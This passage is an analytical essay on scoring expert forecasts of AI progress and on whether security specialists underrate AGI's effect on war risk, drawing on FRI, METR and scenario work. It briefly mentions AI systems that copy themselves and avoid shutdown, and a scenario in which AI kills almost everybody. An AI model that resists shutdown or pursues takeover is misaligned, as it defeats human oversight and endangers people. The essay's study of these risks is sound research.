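The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 almost match the old rate. This is partly coincidence, because the median falls between widely differing forecasts. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more. The old rate also counts solutions by people alone, so a forecaster who gave the same figure for solutions involving AI already expected AI to matter. Still, the typical forecast included little acceleration before the 2030s.

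The experts with high forecasts mostly ignored the base rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. They cited AI's Olympiad results and a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might need a year or 18 months. People with low forecasts tended to leave the statement out or dismiss it as company talk. They discounted the Olympiad results because gifted teenagers can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

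Experts are said to miss structural breaks by forecasting from the old rate. Specialists made that mistake here, but so did superforecasters and the public, whose forecasts were much the same.

### How the fine print changes the score

Mayland's 2% for 2027 reflected the Clay institute's prize rules, not a judgement about AI. The rules require that a solution appear in a suitable publication, that at least two years pass and that mathematicians generally accept it. Mayland took this to mean that a solution had to be published by the end of 2025 to count for 2027. He put more weight than most panelists on Hassabis's statement, which is partly why his figure for 2030 was twice the median.

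If the organisers apply the two-year rule strictly, the 2027 question will resolve no, and Mayland's forecast will earn a nearly perfect score even though AI solved a problem almost 16 months before the deadline. The panel's own wording is looser. According to Murphy and colleagues, it requires credible reports from the Clay institute that someone has found a solution using AI, and those could come before any prize. If people solved the problem with AI's help, a majority of five specialist mathematicians would also have to agree that AI's part was original and important, and probably could not have been done without it.

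The 2030 question is a better test of judgement because the waiting period should be over by then. If it resolves yes, the Brier score will be 0.64 for the median expert's forecast of 20% and 0.36 for Mayland's 40%.

A technicality also decided whether an event counted in the ninth survey, which closed on 10 June 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. A forecaster who had correctly expected governments to step in soon therefore got no credit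 for it in the score.

### A trend in one field and a break in another

The Navier–Stokes solution can be both the continuation of a trend and a structural break, depending on the field. In AI, it followed years of rising scores on increasingly hard mathematics. But it was a break for anyone estimating how fast mathematicians solve great problems, because AI could now do work that only people had done when the rate was one solution in 25 years.

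This may explain why it matters which kind of specialist makes the forecast. In June 2025, 15 months before the solution, the president of the Clay institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis's year and a half would have ended in July 2026, two months before the solution, although a rival company found it. The expert in mathematics, the field affected by the change, was much further off than the expert in AI, the field it came from. The panelists themselves picked out these two remarks, and nobody has scored mathematicians as a group, so the remarks illustrate the idea but don't prove it. The pattern was similar when the British banking law upset forecasts of the demand for money.

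### What short-run accuracy says about the long run

The 2022 tournament mainly covered the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and nobody can score those forecasts for decades. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about the long-run danger from AI. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

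When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 near-term questions with their estimates of the various long-term risks, every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The accuracy scores therefore don't support either the superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk or the higher estimates of the specialists who foresaw more of AI's progress.

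The test was weak, however. A person could do well on the 38 questions by correctly expecting hydrogen to stay expensive and unlikely disasters not to happen, which has little to do with AI. The two sides also disagreed less about the near future, since Karger and colleagues found that people who took AI risk most seriously made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If two people expect nearly the same events by 2025, we can't tell from their 2025 scores which of them is right about 2100.

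Karger and colleagues suspect that participants mainly looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely when a known outcome was less likely to embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

Scored forecasts can still help with one part of a long-run belief. In the LEAP survey on risks, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity at 2% by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. Suppose, as a simplification, that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, and that a forecaster who accepts both figures thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. The total risk is then

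0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If this person raises the chance of rapid progress to 60% because of a run of missed AI forecasts, the total rises to 6.8%, nearly double the earlier estimate. But the short-run record doesn't test the 10%, which depends on what very capable AI would do and how people would respond. It also doesn't test expectations of AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth survey, in which panelists linked rapid progress to gains including a ten-year jump in life expectancy.

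The next large group of the tournament's questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. Both groups will have Brier scores below 0.01 if he does not, but if he does, the specialists will score 0.83 and the superforecasters 0.98.

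## Does the record support the claim that experts will miss the effects of AGI?

Researchers have scored forecasts of AI progress, but nobody can yet score a forecast of how AGI will affect the risk of war. AI analysts who discount security specialists are therefore relying on an argument rather than a forecasting record, and each step of that argument can be checked separately.

### Where the argument comes from

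Several writers have each made part of the argument. Aschenbrenner claims that AGI will change what decides wars. He compares the advantage superintelligence would give to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had a technological lead of twenty or thirty years and crushed Iraq's army with few losses. He also thinks that only a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco, understand what is coming. He says others once called them crazy, but they correctly predicted recent AI progress by following the trends.

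*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes how the change might happen. AI agents begin automating AI research in 2027, progress speeds up enormously, and the United States and China race each other. American defence officials begin to ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, while hawks in Beijing press for action against Taiwan.

Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, on Astral Codex Ten, offers a reason why experts might miss a structural break. In his example, a security guard learns that every noise is the wind and stops checking. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock painted with "there are no robbers" would do his job equally well. Alexander adds that such experts create false confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may become 99.999% sure after hearing several experts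 agree, even though the experts were all repeating the same rule of thumb.

Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Security specialists judge the risk of war from how often wars have happened.
2. AGI will change what produces wars.
3. Forecasts from past frequencies fail when the causes change.
4. Security specialists' estimates of the risk of war are therefore too low.

The statement about past frequencies is sound, because after a structural break a forecast based on the old average is off by the full size of the shift until someone updates it. Alexander's essay supports less of the argument than it seems to, because the risk from its volcano never changes. The queen's experts miss a rare shock rather than a structural break. The essay gives good reason to distrust experts when they all say there is no danger, but it gives no reason to think the danger has grown.

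*International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, argues more directly for a break, saying that governments have no experience to prepare them for "a century of military science occurring every decade". It does not predict when this might happen, and it calls disagreement among experts reasonable.

### Why the old constraints might hold

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against a sudden break. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it and organisations have to adopt them, which can happen only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

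An army faces similar delays, since it has to buy a new system, test it and train people to use it. If that takes fifteen years, rivals have time to respond and specialists have time to revise their views. The Navier–Stokes solution shows that an ability can arrive much sooner than most forecasters expected, but it doesn't refute the argument from slow adoption, because solving a problem is different from reorganising an army. That argument is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no new factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because so much of it is secret, so their essay can't settle a dispute about war.

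Slow adoption does not make AI safe either. *Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, looks at global dangers in two main ways. One is the "normal technology" view, in which AI is a powerful civilian and military tool spreading through institutions that make mistakes.

Security specialists who expect little change make a different argument, about motives. A government tempted to attack a rival's AGI project would have to believe that the rival was close to a decisive lead, and that an attack would stop it with losses the government could bear. Governments have seldom been sure enough of both to start a great war. AGI would make the outcome matter more, but it wouldn't make either judgement easier.

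### Do security specialists count past wars?

No large nuclear war has happened, so there are no past cases to count. Researchers study the risk with formal models, scenarios, war games and surveys, according to an article listed by Harvard's Belfer Center. Work on AGI is similar. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects commissioned papers on how the competition for AGI could affect stability, and CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* sets out how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power. Burdette and Demelash judged a preventive war over AGI unlikely after working through scenarios.

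So the first step is wrong if it means that specialists only use a base rate. A weaker version is still right, because scenarios and models contain assumptions about how governments behave, and those assumptions are also based on the past. Most of the analysts who expected Russia not to invade Ukraine had weighed costs and benefits instead of counting invasions, and they were still wrong. But AI analysts also depend on history, as Aschenbrenner does when he uses the 1991 Gulf War as his best example of a decisive technological lead.

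The argument also takes for granted that specialists' estimates are low. Many are not. Semafor's *Fears of global war grow among security experts* (2025) reports a poll by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in which 40% of the experts expected another world war within ten years. Two world wars in the 125 years to 2025 is a rate of 0.016 a year, which gives a chance of

1 − e^(−0.16) ≈ 15%

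over a decade. A respondent who relied on that rate would have answered no, and one who counted only the years since 1945 would have found no world wars at all. The 40% is a share of respondents, not a probability, but it shows that a large minority were not projecting the past forward. They may not represent the profession. Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), the next edition of the survey, drew its experts from the council's own network.

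Other specialists also sound worried. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats a major conventional war between two nuclear powers as a realistic possibility. In the survey behind the Belfer Center article, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear war that kills at least ten million people by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. In Tetlock's 1997 group, by contrast, the specialists gave lower chances of nuclear war than the generalists did, so specialists evidently aren't always the calmer group.

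Not all experts dismiss AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* found urgent concern about catastrophic AI risks among 111 national security practitioners, although the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on those risks, supported the survey. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* that almost all of them agreed that the future abilities of the best AI systems are highly uncertain, so these experts were not assuming that past conditions would continue.

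The argument therefore applies, at most, to specialists who doubt that AGI in particular will cause a war. They could still expect a war over Taiwan for reasons that predate AGI.

### Which way would a break move the risk?

Suppose that past experience puts the chance of a great-power war over some period at 5%, and that there is a 30% chance of AGI breaking the old pattern. The overall risk is

(chance of no break × old risk) + (chance of a break × new risk)

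If a break raises the risk to 20%, the total is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%. If a break lowers it to 2%, the total is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 2% = 4.1%. These figures are invented, but they show why a failed base rate doesn't reveal the direction of the error. A forecaster who says 5% ignores the same 30% chance of a break in both cases, yet the estimate is too low in the first and slightly too high in the second.

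AGI could plausibly make war rarer. Russia's leaders attacked Ukraine partly because they misjudged how the war would go, and a leader with better analysis might not have invaded. A country with an overwhelming lead might also get its way without fighting. But a rival that saw the lead coming might attack first, and a leader who punishes bad news might ignore the better analysis.

AI analysts disagree about whether AGI would raise or lower the risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of great-power conflict, but they also describe a standoff in which each power can sabotage the other's AI projects, so neither dares to race for dominance. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the United States and China reach an agreement and do not go to war. In one of them, AI systems later kill almost everybody, but an estimate of war risk isn't meant to cover that outcome.

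A better argument for raising the estimate is that a 5% risk can fall by only five points but can rise by far more. If a forecaster thinks a break is equally likely to raise the risk to 20% or lower it to 2%, the average risk after a break is 11% and the overall risk is 6.8%. With these numbers, the forecaster's estimate should be above 5% if the chance that a break raises the risk is more than one in six.

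This is a reason for a modest increase whether or not specialists are biased, but it depends on how bad the dangerous break is. If that break leads to 8% instead of 20%, even odds bring the total back to 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the original 5% ignored AGI. Burdette and Demelash's estimate is about a war over AGI, so raising it to allow for AGI would count AGI's effect twice.

### Who is the specialist here?

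The calculation needs numbers from two fields. The 30% chance of a break depends partly on what AI will be able to do and when, which AI researchers know most about. The 20% or 2% depends on how governments would react, which is a specialty of deterrence scholars. AI researchers and deterrence scholars are generalists in each other's fields.

The record offers some evidence that specialists forecast better than generalists in their own fields. AI specialists came closer than superforecasters in predicting AI progress, and nuclear proliferation specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would test a bomb. Neither result is a reason to rely on AI researchers to predict what a Chinese leader would do, or on deterrence scholars to predict when AI will be able to track submarines.

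*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post by a writer on AI who claims no expertise on China, sensibly relies on China specialists for the risk of a war over Taiwan, which worries many of them. The writer criticises AI forecasts for assuming that any such war would be largely about AI, when it could come before either government takes AGI seriously. In this case, the specialists' ordinary knowledge of China's army supplied something the AI forecasters had left out.

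### Does foreseeing the AI boom make someone a good judge?

Correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, which weakens Aschenbrenner's appeal to past success. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang derived this result from a formal model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economists. In the surveys, the economist with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst record overall.

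An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a crash comes in one year out of twenty. Fifty bold forecasters each predict a crash every other year, roughly at random, so 25 of them are right when it comes. Fifty careful forecasters each predict a crash only once in twenty years, but with some skill, so 10 of them are right. Someone who predicted the crash then has a 71% chance of being a bold forecaster, even though each bold forecaster also raises nine or ten false alarms in the quiet years. Tetlock's hedgehogs got some of their bold forecasts right in much the same way.

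The several correct calls that AI forecasters can cite are good evidence only if somebody has also counted the calls that failed. In this example, after two crashes, about twelve bold forecasters and two careful ones will have called both, so a forecaster with two successes is even more likely to be bold.

AI specialists forecast AI progress better than superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament, which fixed its questions in advance, and Todd's review points the same way. Forecasts have erred in both directions. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, was 88%, while the actual result was 81%. This record is better evidence than one lucky forecast, although most of the successes come from the same underlying trend.

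The individual authors are harder to judge. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* anticipated much of the rise of chatbots, but it is a story rather than a list of probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard when the scenario came out, a record that rests on more than one bold guess.

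But these successes are mainly evidence about AI progress. They justify giving AI forecasters' dates more weight than many people did in 2022, which may raise the 30% in the calculation, but they are little help in deciding between 20% and 2%.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

Tetlock and colleagues have proposed that rival schools settle such disputes by working together on questions whose answers would count against one side or the other. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics. All the concerned participants were specialists in the subject. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

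Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. At the start, the median estimate was 25% among concerned participants and 0.10% among sceptics. They then spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

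The forecasts moved little, and some of that movement was unrelated to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap between the two sides, because each could summarise the other's case well.

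Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a useful crux, a concerned person starts with an estimate of 25%. There is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it will be no, which would raise it to 29.7%. The average weighted by these chances is still 25%, because someone who expected their estimate to change on average should already have revised it.

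One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities in an AI system, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress would narrow it even less, so a correct forecast of AI's next test score will do little to end the dispute.

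Despite their different headline figures, both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

Both groups were also reasoning from the past. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. These are base rates for different classes of events, and no statistical rule determines which class AGI belongs to.

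The specialists here expected the break, and most of the people who expected slow change were generalists with excellent track records. This doesn't fit well with the claim that generalists notice breaks sooner. The generalists may be slower to see the break, or better at resisting a dramatic story. The figures also don't represent AI experts as a whole, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and many of the concerned participants came through the project's funder.

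### Agreement on speed, but not on what follows

METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, tested whether better evidence about AI progress would bring the two sides closer to agreement. Eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in how well AI systems use it.

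| Forecast | AI forecasting experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Progress three times as fast | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

Evidence that AI could outperform people at a month of open-ended research would nearly end the disagreement about how fast AI will progress, but not the disagreement about its consequences. Even when METR told participants to assume that progress had become three or ten times as fast, the experts gave extreme events much higher probabilities than the other participants did. These events included a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in a single year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19.

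The experts generally took threefold progress to mean AGI, and thought AGI would transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to limit the change. The organisers had picked the experts for their knowledge of AI, so most were outside their own fields when forecasting energy use and disasters. With eighteen participants, and some forecasts several orders of magnitude apart, the medians could change a lot if a few people answered differently.

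By November 2026, the debate about speed had shifted towards the AI analysts' view. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the military news site Defense One that AI was speeding up research and that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive the following year. If the pilot study's results generalise, sceptics who accept this may still see no reason to expect upheaval.

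### What the expert panel expects for security

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is larger and less selected for strong views. In its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. This time superforecasters gave the highest median, 70%, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Participants most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

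The panel's forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity are also relevant to war, although that threshold is very high, since the Second World War killed about 3%. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 15% from all causes, including 10% directly from AI, which leaves about five percentage points for everything else. If progress is slow, the AI risk is 2%, or roughly 30% of the total, which again leaves about five points.

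This check is rough because medians don't subtract exactly. But if panelists expected rapid progress to set off huge wars between governments without AI being the direct cause, the remainder should be larger in the rapid case. They seem to expect AI to add its own danger more than to worsen existing ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces regularly updated forecasts from four leading AI models. In September 2026, the models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe of this size by 2050 was 6%, three times the expert panel's 2%. Individual models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

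Models that match superforecasters on short-range questions may not offer a neutral way to settle whether experts will miss the effects of AGI. Nobody has tested the models on a structural break of this kind, and their training text presumably includes both sides of that argument. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, quoted in the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, also argues that "machines are backward looking by definition" where data are sparse and conditions are changing. His company sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.
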